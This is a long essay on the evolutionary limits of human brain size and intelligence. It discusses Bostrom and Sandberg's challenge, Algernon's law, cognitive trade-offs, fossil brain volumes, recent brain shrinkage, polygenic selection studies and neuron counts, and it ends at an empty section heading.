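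Bostrom and Sandberg illustrate value discordance with mathematical ability. Suppose people with more of it spent longer on problems and less time looking for a mate. Selection would then work against the ability, yet many people would happily accept the exchange. Bostrom and Sandberg add that this argument requires a plausible account of how the change would have reduced fitness. Without one, the harm may be something people would also want to avoid, such as a serious illness.

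Discordance can also arise between an individual and a group. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is compassion, which might have benefited a band of hunter-gatherers while reducing the fitness of the person who had it. Inventiveness could work similarly. If one person devises a better trap and the neighbours copy it, everyone eats better, but the inventor has hardly any more children than the others. Selection would then favour less inventiveness than would be best for the group.

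One evolutionary restriction is that living cells can't make some materials. DNA codes for proteins, which work in water and can exert only weak chemical forces. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about 20 times the energy released by the reaction that powers most enzymes, so no animal has diamond teeth. For similar reasons, Bostrom and Sandberg think evolution probably could not have added fast silicon chips to a brain, however useful they would have been.

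Natural selection is also slow, so some useful mutations have probably not had time to spread. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation that increases fitness by 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. With an advantage of 10 per cent, it takes 92 generations. They describe the mutation as recessive, meaning that it affects only people who inherit two copies, but their figures fit a mutation that helps people with a single copy. A recessive mutation would take about a thousand times longer, because almost nobody has two copies of a rare gene.

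Lack of time is a poor explanation for why human brains are not larger, however. A rise from about 450 to 1,400 cubic centimetres over three million years is less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation. Living adults differ by hundreds of cubic centimetres, and some of that variation is inherited, so strong and steady selection could have enlarged brains much faster. Bostrom and Sandberg draw a similar conclusion from an estimate that selection on brain weight was weak during the Pleistocene, the period of the ice ages. They take this as a sign that trade-offs were limiting brain size even while it was growing. They also suggest that such growth requires fairly simple genetic control. If trade-offs were the limit, brains stayed close to the size at which benefits and drawbacks balanced, and grew as that size increased.

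### Stuck at a local optimum

A *local optimum* is a design that any small change makes worse, although some large change would make it better. Natural selection gets stuck at such points because it proceeds by small steps, and each step has to work in the animals that carry it. It cannot favour a worse brain now because that brain would lead to a better one a thousand generations later.

The human appendix may be a trait that natural selection can't remove gradually. An infected appendix can kill, and Bostrom and Sandberg think that people without an appendix would have had higher fitness in the past. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so people with genes for a slightly smaller one are probably worse off.

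Improvements that need several changes at once face the same problem. Suppose two mutations together would make a brain work better, but each does harm on its own. Selection keeps both rare. If one person in 10,000 has each mutation, chance brings them together in about one person in 100 million, and far fewer people than that were alive at any time in the Stone Age. Even someone who had both would pass both to only about one child in four. A genetic engineer who knew which combination to aim for could introduce both at once.

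Selection also can't discard an old design and start again, because every generation has to survive. The human brain is an enlarged and modified version of earlier primate brains, which were modified from still earlier brains, all made of neurons. A system built differently from the beginning might be much better at reasoning, but there may be no series of small, useful changes that leads to it from a working brain.

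A single gene variant can also have both a benefit and a harm. One variant of the gene for apolipoprotein E, a protein that carries fats, increases the risk of Alzheimer's disease from middle age. It also reduces diarrhoea in childhood and may protect a child's mental development. Many people have had their children before the disease appears, so selection can favour the variant despite the harm. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, evolution usually gets around such trade-offs eventually, for example through other genes that counteract the harm, but this can take a very long time.

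Local optima may explain why the brain's basic plan changed so little while its size tripled, but they don't explain why brains stopped getting larger. Brains had grown by small steps for millions of years, so getting bigger didn't require passing through a less fit stage. Local optima also leave open how intelligent a brain with a different plan could be.

### Algernon's law

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made an earlier, blunter version of Bostrom and Sandberg's challenge in *Algernon's Law* (1996), claiming that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which a mouse's intelligence rises after surgery and then collapses. Yudkowsky reasoned that if a simple change could make people much more intelligent, it would already have occurred as a mutation, and it would have spread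 to everyone unless it did comparable harm. A simple change that most people lack must therefore have side effects that outweigh its benefits, at least for reproduction.

The claim does not rule out small improvements, complicated ones, or any whose drawback matters to genes but not to the people who have them. Yudkowsky called it a tool rather than a physical law, and he described ways around it. One is specialisation, in which one ability gets more neurons and others get fewer. Better chess would not have made up for being worse at avoiding tigers, but someone who no longer has to worry about tigers might welcome the exchange. Another is to design a set of changes that are harmful separately but make up for one another's faults, which evolution would take aeons to assemble.

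Yudkowsky later dismissed this formulation as a product of his "wild and reckless youth". His more careful version is that *genetically* easy changes should be expected to reduce fitness. The qualifier matters because a change that is easy for a surgeon or a chemist to make can be very hard to produce by mutation. People never evolved the ability to make penicillin when they had an infection, though it would have saved many lives. The absence of a useful chemical from the body is therefore not much evidence that taking it would be harmful.

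The essayist Gwern Branwen combined the idea with Bostrom and Sandberg's challenge to judge drugs that people take to improve their thinking. He doubted most of them, except stimulants and modafinil. For a drug to pass, there has to be some reason why the body doesn't already produce the same effect. *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, a mailing-list post, shows how demanding this can be. A drug that made people cleverer but took away their interest in reproduction would pass only if the added intelligence itself caused the loss. If the particular chemical caused it, a mutation might have produced the intelligence without the loss.

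Some people interpret Algernon's law more strictly, to mean that any gain in one ability must come at the expense of another. *What is Algernon's Law?* partly accepts a looser version but rejects this one, in part because human surroundings have changed faster than evolution could follow. Iodine also counts against the strict version. The body needs it to make thyroid hormones, and a child who gets too little can suffer lasting mental impairment. No mutation could supply it, because cells can't make a chemical element. Adding it to salt is cheap and need not weaken any other ability.

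### Trade-offs within the mind

One mental ability can still limit another. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig, whose work the Association for Psychological Science summarised, argue that such trade-offs help explain why people aren't smarter. They first describe trade-offs within a single task, where too much of an ability does harm. Attention is the clearest case, because a person who concentrates on one thing must eventually turn to the next.

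A berry picker can stand in for their mathematical example. Suppose that it takes 5 seconds to walk between bushes, and that after t seconds at a bush, the picker has collected a share F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) of its berries. Berries take longer to find as the bush empties. The picking rate, including the walk, is F(t)/(t + 5), which is highest when the picker leaves after about 2.9 seconds with 83 per cent of the berries. A picker persistent enough to stay for 10 seconds would get nearly every berry on each bush, but over a third fewer berries per second.

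Results with drugs partly fit this picture. Hills and Hertwig cite a study in which modafinil helped people with lower IQs but not those with higher ones. In another, amphetamine improved low scorers' performance on a word-association task and worsened high scorers'. The second result could be partly an artefact if the researchers sorted people by a single earlier score on the same task. Some people score unusually high or low by luck, and they tend to score closer to the average next time, with or without a drug.

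Hills and Hertwig also describe trade-offs between different abilities. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Yet he struggled to remember faces, because he noticed every change of expression and each one made the face look different. People with a large working memory, which is the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are trying to ignore. Mice that scientists engineered for better memory were also more sensitive to pain. Shereshevskii is only one case, though, and failing to notice your name is a drawback only if the interruption was important.

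The evidence for their most dramatic example is much weaker. They report that selection raised intelligence among Ashkenazi Jews over about 2,000 years, with inherited disorders such as Tay-Sachs and Gaucher's disease as a side effect. On this theory, one copy of the gene helps the brain and two copies cause the disease, much as one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria and two cause anaemia. Bostrom and Sandberg call the evidence linking Gaucher's disease to cognition indirect, because it is based on how many patients work in occupations that correlate with high IQ. Testing the theory requires a comparison between people with one copy and people with none, but neither pair reports such a comparison. Harmful genes can also become common by chance in a population descended from a few founders.

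Even if trade-offs between abilities are common, they may apply only to a brain of a given size. Suppose that 100 units of tissue serve two equally useful abilities, and that performance at each is the square root of the units it gets. An even split gives 7.1 for each. Moving 20 units from one to the other raises the favoured ability by 1.3 and lowers the other by 1.6, which is a net loss. Hills and Hertwig expect this asymmetry wherever evolution has found the best balance, and so they think a mind with every ability enhanced is extremely unlikely. But a brain with 140 units could give 70 to each ability and raise both to 8.4. Whether that was worth the extra tissue would depend on C(s).

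Physical health doesn't seem to suffer as intelligence rises. *Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, cites a study of 1.2 million Swedes in which people with higher IQs tended to be physically fitter. They also have lower rates of heart disease, stroke and diabetes. This is good evidence that clever people don't have to be frail, but it doesn't rule out a trade-off. Rich people tend to own both bigger houses and better cars, even though money spent on a house can't also buy a car. Similarly, someone who was well fed as a child and has few harmful mutations may do better than average at everything and still be unable to improve one trait without giving up some of another.

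### Have the easy gains already gone?

There is a good case that natural selection has left few ways to increase human intelligence with only minor drawbacks. Intelligence has been useful to our ancestors for millions of years. By Bostrom and Sandberg's method, a mutation that increased fitness by 1 per cent would spread from one copy in 10,000 to half of all copies in about 920 generations, or 23,000 years. Three million years is long enough for that to happen 130 times in a row, and many mutations can spread at once. A common mutation that made people noticeably more intelligent with only minor drawbacks should therefore have become standard long ago.

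The history of medicine supports the same conclusion. Bostrom and Sandberg mention drugs and diets that doctors recommended based on large clinical trials and later found to be harmful. Most were attempts to repair something that had gone wrong, which ought to be easier than improving a healthy brain. They also warn against assuming too quickly that evolution lacked the means for an improvement, since it has often achieved with simple materials what engineers still can't do with advanced ones. When none of their three answers fits a proposed change, they see strong reason to expect it to fail.

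JanBrauner (2019), in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, rejects the argument that research on simple changes to brain chemistry is unpromising. According to that argument, better thinking is an advantage, so evolution has already optimised it and simple changes are unlikely to help. JanBrauner offers iodine and coffee as counterexamples, but neither weakens the argument much. Iodine prevents a deficiency, and the argument is about improving on a healthy brain. Coffee makes people more alert for a few hours but sometimes causes anxiety or disrupts sleep, which is roughly what someone who believed in trade-offs would expect.

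Selection misses some improvements even when they are simple. A new mutation begins in one person, who may die young or happen not to pass it on. A standard result in population genetics is that a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of escaping such accidental loss. A particular mutation might have to arise dozens of times before it spread, and in a small population that could take millions of years. Such losses matter less for brain size because many genes affect it, so if one useful mutation disappears, another can have the same effect.

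The case is therefore fairly strong for changes that many mutations could have produced and that would have led to more offspring in the past. It is weaker for rare mutations and hardly applies to designs that selection could never reach. It also covers only gains in intelligence that led to more offspring. In the example that peaks at 1.4 kilograms, selection has used up every such gain from adding tissue. Yet doubling the brain again would add about 60 per cent as much intelligence as the whole increase from *Australopithecus* to modern humans.

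## When did brains stop growing, and did intelligence stop paying?

Fossil skulls show roughly when brains grew and when they stopped, because the brain nearly fills the space inside the skull. Researchers measure this space, called the endocranial volume, by making a cast and seeing how much water it displaces, or by calculating it from a CT scan. Most fossils need some reconstruction first, and the two methods can disagree. For one skull from Java, the cast gave 870 millilitres and the CT scan gave 959. The averages below are mostly from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*.

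| Hominin | Years ago | Mean volume (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.5–4.3 million | 300–350 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | Over 2 million to 1.5 million | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Lake Turkana) | 1.6–1.5 million | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million to 110,000 | 959 | 15 |
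| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 | 512 | 2 |
| Neanderthals | At least 175,000 to 40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000–50,000 | 426 | 1 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Palaeolithic | 50,000–12,000 | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, recent | Present | 1,330 | Over 500 |

For about the first four million years, hominin brains stayed close to the size of a chimpanzee's, which averages 405 millilitres. At least one of the australopiths, the group that includes *Australopithecus*, was making stone tools before about 2.8 million years ago, but australopith brains did not grow noticeably afterwards.

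Larger brains were not worth having for every hominin, as two of the smallest brains in the table are among the most recent. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa at the same time as the Neanderthals and perhaps the first *Homo sapiens*, with a brain barely larger than an australopith's. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, stood about a metre tall and made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. It may have inherited its small brain from a small-brained ancestor, or its brain may have shrunk on the island. In *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution*, Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues (2010) compared the possible reductions with those in other primates. Descent from an average *Homo erectus* was consistent with those reductions only if *Homo floresiensis* weighed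 about 16 kilograms. Descent from *Homo habilis*, or from the small-brained hominins found at Dmanisi in Georgia, was consistent with them at any weight from 16 to 24 kilograms.

### Steady growth or bursts?

Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew within species, with later members having larger brains than earlier ones. Earlier studies had often mixed this trend with another, in which later species have larger brains than earlier species. The team tested for both trends using 285 fossil skulls. For the 184 skulls with no matching estimate of body weight, they drew weights at random from the range known for each species. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different weights, dates and family trees, and also varied which species a skull was assigned to where experts disagreed.

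The trend was clear only within species. Brains grew slowly in early hominins such as *Australopithecus africanus* and fastest in the Neanderthals. Larger-bodied species also had larger brains, and Püschel and colleagues think that increases in body size when new species formed helped preserve earlier gains in brain size.

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* concludes almost the opposite, that most increases came with the arrival of new species. African skulls from about 2 million to 900,000 years ago, for example, show no consistent growth. The dispute is partly about how skulls are classified. In Java, average endocranial volume rose from 917 millilitres at Sangiran, over a million years ago, to 1,148 at Ngandong, about 110,000 years ago. This is growth of a quarter within one species if all these skulls belong to *Homo erectus*, but a jump between species if the Ngandong people were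 a separate one. Püschel and colleagues tried several other classifications and got much the same result, so classification probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) treated the broad line leading to modern humans as one series. He combined data from fourteen studies, grouped the data into periods of 100,000 years, and found that brains grew in two phases, from 2 to 1.5 million years ago and from 700,000 to about 10,000 years ago. Brain size changed little between those phases and from 3.2 to 2 million years ago.

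If Gingerich is right, brain growth had already stopped once for 800,000 years and then started again. Towards the end of that pause, a brain of about a litre could have seemed the largest that was useful to a primate. The present halt has lasted less than half as long, even by the earliest proposed start date, so its length is no reason to think it permanent.

The present halt in our line's brain growth may have begun 300,000 years ago or as recently as 10,000 years ago. Gingerich finds that growth continued almost to the end of the last ice age. Püschel and colleagues also find growth within *Homo sapiens*, though their fossils end around then too. But *Human brains have shrunk* (DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues, 2023) finds no trend in our species between 300,000 and 12,000 years ago. Two skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, support an early halt. Their brain volumes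 are 1,375 and 1,467 millilitres, well within the range of living people, although not everyone assigns them to *Homo sapiens*.

### Humans and the mammalian pattern

Larger mammals usually have larger brains, and for about a century biologists described the relationship with the formula

y = axᵇ

where y is brain mass, x is body mass, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.75, doubling the body always multiplies the brain by 1.68, whether the animal is a mouse or a whale. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, compared 1,504 species and found that this rule is wrong. In larger mammals, brain size rises less for a given proportional increase in body size, and the effect is about 44 per cent weaker in the largest mammals than in the smallest. Brains keep getting bigger with body size, but by less and less.

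Venditti and colleagues tested two obvious explanations for the curve, that large brains become too hard to wire or use too much energy. The curve remained in both tests. For wiring, they used scans of 104 species to measure how many steps separate one part of the brain from another. For energy, they used the resting metabolic rates of 572 species. The wiring test was fairly small, and they call its results preliminary. They also found a similar curve in 1,182 species of birds, so the cause is unlikely to be peculiar to the mammalian brain.

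Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, then found the same curve across 4,679 species, from bees to whales. In 376 vertebrate species with enough individual measurements, they found that larger individuals usually have larger brains than smaller members of their own species, but this relationship tends to be weaker in species with bigger bodies. When they accounted for this, the curve across species disappeared. Nobody yet knows why the relationship weakens.

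The curve gives the usual brain size for a given body size, and human brains are far larger than it predicts. It does not set a maximum size. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 7.8 kilograms, more than five times as much as ours, so mammals can grow and feed far more brain tissue than people have.

Venditti and colleagues estimate that relative brain size evolved 23 times faster on the branch leading to humans than the background rate for mammals. In their model the rate applies to the variance of the change, so the typical change over the same period is nearly five times as large (the square root of 23). The human branch also continued an older trend. Among primates, brains grew on more than 80 per cent of the branches of the family tree, while bodies grew on fewer than 65 per cent. Carnivores and rodents show weaker trends, and no other group of mammals in the study shows one.

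Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, also found that hominin brains grew at an accelerating rate relative to body size. Their best model combined acceleration with a steady trend towards larger brains, but it fitted only slightly better than a model with acceleration alone. These studies show no sign of growth slowing as it neared a limit. This is weak evidence against a design limit that brains approached gradually, but not against one they reached abruptly.

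### Have brains shrunk since the ice age?

Brains are now 11 per cent smaller on average than in the late Palaeolithic (see table). In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) dated the start of this reduction to about 3,000 years ago. They collected 987 skulls from almost ten million years of ape and human evolution and used change-point analysis, which fits a line in segments and looks for the dates when its slope changes.

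Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, objected that the sample could not support this date. More than half the skulls (578) came from the most recent hundred years, and only 23 came from the key period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. They kept only *Homo sapiens*, averaged the skulls from each century, and found no change in brain size over the past 300,000 years or the past 30,000. They concluded that it had been "remarkably stable".

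Although averaging by century solves one problem, *Human brains have shrunk* points out in reply that it gives a single unusual skull from a century with no other finds as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. Averaging also leaves few data points, so the analysis could easily miss a real decrease. Villmoare and Grabowski report almost exactly the same slope and the same p-value for both periods, which would be a strange coincidence and may be a copying error.

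In their reply, DeSilva and co-authors removed a disputed nineteenth-century skull collection, corrected several entries and added more skulls, including 13 from the thinly sampled period. Their 136 skulls from before the end of the ice age average 1,458 cubic centimetres. Their recent skulls average 1,304, while a separate worldwide sample of 5,288 recent skulls averages 1,349. The decrease is therefore between about 100 and 150 cubic centimetres, depending on which recent sample is used. They also list 19 earlier studies that found a reduction, averaging 8.5 per cent.

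The list includes two studies by Jeffrey Stibel, who also co-wrote the reply. His 2021 paper found a 5 per cent decrease in brain size since the Pleistocene. In 2023 he reported that people who lived between 50,000 and 12,000 years ago had brains 10.7 per cent larger than people since. The gap between these figures shows how much the estimate depends on which skulls a researcher includes.

Brains probably did shrink, since researchers using different skulls and measurement methods have found a decrease. The amount is less certain because the surviving fossils are not a random sample of the people who lived then. If a larger share of them came from men, for example, the decrease would look bigger than it was. The date of 3,000 years ago is even less certain. The reply shows that skulls from before that date are larger on average than skulls from after it, but this would also be true if the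 shrinkage had begun 8,000 years ago.

People's bodies also became smaller after the ice age, which explains some of the reduction in brain size. *Shrunken Social Brains?*, a modelling study, accepts earlier findings that brains shrank by more than the change in body size would predict. Cows, pigs and other domesticated animals also have smaller brains than their wild ancestors, though the cause may not be the same in people.

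### Did culture take over some of the work?

DeSilva and colleagues suggest that people in large societies needed less brain tissue because they could rely on one another's knowledge. A hunter-gatherer has to know how to find food, make tools and treat wounds, whereas a potter in a town can rely on farmers and healers. If shared knowledge made a smaller brain less of a handicap, selection could favour smaller brains because they need less food. DeSilva and colleagues compare this with ants, whose brains have grown in some species and shrunk in others as their societies became more complex.

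The theory seems to conflict with the social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved larger brains to manage life in larger groups. On that hypothesis, brains should have grown, or at least stayed the same size, when people settled in towns. Both can be true if larger brains are an advantage in groups only until members begin to specialise.

Farming and complex societies began at very different times in different regions, which allows a good test of the theory. If specialisation caused the shrinkage, brains should have shrunk soon after these changes in each place. Villmoare and Grabowski point out that the 2021 data could not show whether this happened, because they mixed skulls from all over the world. The theory also requires selection to have worked fairly quickly, because 3,000 years is only about 120 generations. That is possible for a trait affected by many genes, but it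 makes the uncertain date of the shrinkage important.

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* proposes that thinking in symbols used less brain tissue than the older, more intuitive kind of thought. In this account, once people had language, a smaller brain could do more, and the extra tissue used food without any benefit. The timing is a difficulty, because the paper dates symbolic thought to about 100,000 years ago or somewhat earlier, but its largest average brain volume is for people who lived tens of thousands of years later.

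A mathematical model of brain growth also produces a decrease, without requiring a recent change in society. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) predicts that brain size peaked about 180,000 years ago and then fell by around 20 grams. The fossil record suggests a far larger and much later loss.

In all these explanations, brain size reflects a balance between benefits and drawbacks, and they differ mainly on which of the two changed. None requires people to have become less intelligent. Even if the balance shifted, there could still have been a design limit just above the late Palaeolithic average, because brains held back by such a limit would also shrink if large brains became less useful.

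### Did intelligence still bring more children?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts that general intelligence favours survival at all. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has already created threats to its own existence. Without anything like our intelligence, horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion. Klotz adds that mass extinctions have not tended to spare the cleverest animals.

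The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the horseshoe crabs are several related genera and *Homo sapiens* is a single species. The primates would be a closer match, and their brains have been getting larger for over 55 million years. More importantly, how long a species lasts has little to do with what selection favours within it. Selection would favour a gene that helped its carriers raise more children even if it made the whole species more likely to die out a million years later. Klotz accepts that intelligence can have large short-term benefits, and cites evidence that birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in a given period.

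Human population growth also doesn't show whether intelligence brought more offspring. The population rose from perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago to over eight billion today, largely thanks to technology, but inventions help the people who copy them as much as the inventors. Researchers have to compare people within the same population instead.

Genetic studies do this with polygenic scores. Researchers compare the DNA of a very large number of people to find variants that are slightly more common among those who spent longer at school. Most variants make a tiny difference, so researchers add up thousands of them to get one score for each person. They can then check whether people with high scores have more or fewer children than others, or whether the variants behind a high score have become more common over the centuries.

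These scores do not measure intelligence. People stay at school for many reasons, including persistence, good health, parents' money and the schools nearby. In *Investigating the genetic architecture of noncognitive skills using GWAS-by-subtraction*, Demange, Malanchini and colleagues (2021) estimated that 57 per cent of the genetic variation in schooling is unrelated to performance on cognitive tests. The score for schooling could therefore change without any change in the genes that affect intelligence. Some of the variants may also reflect the homes parents provide, since parents pass on both genes and circumstances.

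The largest study of the distant past is a preprint from David Reich's ancient-DNA laboratory at Harvard, *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation* (Akbari et al., 2024). The team analysed DNA from 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years and 6,510 living people. Migration can also make gene variants more common, so the team looked for changes that continued in the same direction after allowing for shared ancestry. They found hundreds of variants under selection. Combinations of variants now associated with higher intelligence test scores, more schooling and higher household income had all become more common. For scale, the genetic score for body fat, which showed one of the clearest changes, fell by about one standard deviation in ten thousand years.

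If this result holds, selection in that region favoured variants linked to cognitive performance during the same period in which brains are thought to have shrunk. That would be good evidence that greater intelligence could still be an advantage after extra brain tissue had stopped being one. But Akbari and colleagues warn that all these traits were measured in modern industrial societies. A variant that helps someone through university today might have spread in the Bronze Age because it protected children from an infection. The finding therefore suggests, but doesn't show, that cleverer farmers had more surviving children.

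In recent populations, selection seems to run the other way. Kong and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied the reproductive histories of 109,120 Icelanders. People with higher genetic scores for schooling had fewer children and had them later, and the effect was stronger in women. It remained after the team accounted for how much schooling people had actually received, so time spent studying doesn't fully explain it. Among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. Because the score captures only some of the relevant genes, the full genetic decline could be two or three times as fast.

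The average score fell by 0.01 standard deviations per decade, and at that rate it would take a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation. That is fast for evolution but slow on a human timescale. Icelanders spent more and more years at school during the decline, because changes in society had a much larger effect than changes in genes.

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) found a similar pattern in Britain, reported in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*. They compared 33 polygenic scores with the number of children in two generations, using data from 409,629 people. Scores that predicted more education, higher earnings and better health also predicted fewer children. The pattern was strongest among people with lower incomes or less education, people who became parents young, and people without a partner at home. It reversed among people who had their first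 child later.

They explain this with the economics of raising children. Someone with a high wage gives up more money by staying at home with a baby, which is a reason to have fewer children, but can also afford a large family more easily. The lost pay is likely to matter more to a young single parent, while the ability to afford more children may matter more to an older couple. This explanation fits the data reasonably well, though a study of this kind can't show that wages are the cause. The people in the database are also volunteers, who tend to be healthier and better educated than the British population.

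If Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui are right, this is a case of Bostrom and Sandberg's value discordance, since the abilities that bring people better health and higher pay also lead them to have fewer children. Modern fertility therefore can't tell us whether minds are near a limit. It also can't explain why brains stopped growing, because reliable contraception and paid careers arrived thousands of years after they stopped.

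### Are people only just clever enough for civilisation?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that humans are probably about the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, and that we started one because we were the first species able to. He reasons that intelligence evolves over hundreds of thousands of years while technology can develop in a few thousand, so the first species clever enough would have built cities and computers before evolution could make it much cleverer. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, or 480 generations, which is consistent with this.

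The long period before farming makes the argument harder to assess. If our ancestors had brains of modern size 300,000 years ago, they spent 96 per cent of the time since then without farming. Perhaps they were clever enough all along but lacked something else, such as a stable climate, a dense population or enough accumulated knowledge. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the ice age, which a change in climate explains much better than a rise in intelligence in all those places at once. If so, people may have been well above the minimum intelligence for civilisation when they began farming, because a species won't necessarily develop civilisation as soon as it is capable of it.

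But the same delay can support Bostrom's view. A much more intelligent species might have discovered farming in a few generations despite a difficult climate, or found another way to feed a large population. People took almost 300,000 years and needed an unusually good climate, which is roughly what one would expect of a species barely able to develop farming.

It also matters whether intelligence rose during the long wait. If it rose along with brain size until 10,000 years ago, as Gingerich's dates would allow, the final increase might have made civilisation possible. If it stayed the same for 300,000 years, people got no further above the minimum needed for civilisation, but they might have been far above it from the beginning. We can't tell from skull volume, because a brain can improve without growing. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and never farmed, but they died out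 during the ice age, before anyone had farmed.

Bostrom's argument also depends on intelligence having been the last requirement to be met. Civilisation also needs hands that can make things and a way to pass on detailed knowledge. A species that was clever enough for a million years before it could speak would start building a civilisation with more intelligence than the task needed. Nobody knows which requirement humans met last, so the assumption is plausible but far from established. If it is true, building a civilisation never required more intelligence than ours, and the absence of a cleverer species on Earth is very weak evidence that one is impossible.

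## How much intelligence does more brain buy?

In the fitness formula, I′(s) is the intelligence that the next gram of brain adds. Nobody can measure it in our ancestors, but researchers have estimated something like it by comparing living species and by comparing living people.

### Why brain weight misleads

An elephant's brain is two to three times as heavy as ours, and some whales have brains four to six times as heavy. For decades the usual explanation for why these animals don't outthink us was that a big body needs a big brain to run it, so only the surplus counts. The *encephalization quotient* measures that surplus by dividing an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body:

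EQ = brain mass ÷ (a × body massᵇ)

Humans have the highest quotient, about 7. But Herculano-Houzel, in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), points out that capuchin monkeys have very high quotients and still do worse than gorillas on cognitive tests. The quotient also relies on the simple rule that Venditti and colleagues found to be wrong. That rule predicts larger brains for large mammals than it should, so the quotient understates how large whales' brains are for their bodies.

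Brain weight alone is no better a guide to intelligence across distantly related groups. A cow and a chimpanzee behave very differently, though both have brains of about 400 grams. So do a rhesus monkey and a capybara, a very large rodent, whose brains also weigh about the same. Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke argued in 2005 that the numbers of cortical neurons and of connections between them are a better guide than the quotient.

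### What neuron counts add

In the interview *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (Muehlhauser 2014), Herculano-Houzel explains how her laboratory counts neurons. Her team turns preserved brain tissue into a soup in which only the cells' nuclei remain whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so the team can stain the nuclei, count them in small samples and estimate the total from those counts. Processing a human-sized brain this way takes about a month. The older method is to slice the brain and count cells at selected places, which preserves their positions but works poorly for a whole brain because some regions are much denser than others.

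The counts showed that brain weight rises faster with the number of neurons in rodents than in primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as heavy. If a rodent lineage and a primate lineage started with identical brains and each multiplied its neurons by a hundred, the rodent brain would end up at least ten times as heavy as the primate brain.

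The difference comes from the size of the neurons, including their axons and branches. If every neuron in a growing cortex kept its share of long-distance connections, the volume of the cortex would rise with the number of neurons to the power of 4/3, so ten times the neurons would need about 22 times the space. In rodents the power is higher, at 1.65, because the average neuron gets larger as the cortex grows. In primates it is 0.97, according to *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*. Primates save space by keeping more of their connections local. When the number of neurons in a primate cortex rises tenfold, the number that send axons through the white matter rises only about sevenfold, and those axons stay about as thick as before.

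A brain with 86 billion neurons would be impossibly heavy if it were built like a rodent's. Primates avoided this limit by arranging the same kind of cell differently, but someone who knew only rodents might have concluded that it applied to all brains.

### Elephants and pilot whales

*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times as many as in a human's. Herculano-Houzel had predicted that the elephant would have fewer than we do, despite its larger brain. Of the 257 billion, 251 billion were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex is twice the size of a human's but has only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex,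 and the elephant has 45. Herculano-Houzel suspects that the extra ones control the trunk, which weighs about 90 kilograms and can make very fine movements.

Herculano-Houzel concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex limits cognitive ability, provided the cerebellum has enough neurons to support it. This fits observations of elephants, which have excellent long-term memories but are less able than chimpanzees at using tools or recognising themselves in a mirror, according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*. However, she settled on the cortex after seeing the elephant's neuron count, so the idea needs testing on other animals.

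Pilot whales, which are large dolphins, are a difficult case for the idea that more neurons in the neocortex mean more intelligence. A study of ten long-finned pilot whales, described in Scientific American, estimated that they have 37.2 billion neocortical neurons, about twice the human number. The researchers counted neurons in a few slices and extrapolated, which could have introduced error. But the same method gives about 21 billion for people, so the difference in method explains only a little of the gap.

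If the number is right, a cortical neuron must contribute less to intelligence in a pilot whale than in a person, perhaps because it is simpler or has less useful connections. People may also underestimate pilot whales, since an animal without hands can't make tools however clever it is. But pilot whales have no known language and no obvious talent for abstract thought, so they probably don't outthink us. Neuron count helps explain why a chimpanzee outperforms a cow, but the whales show that it can't be the whole explanation.

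### Brain volume and test scores

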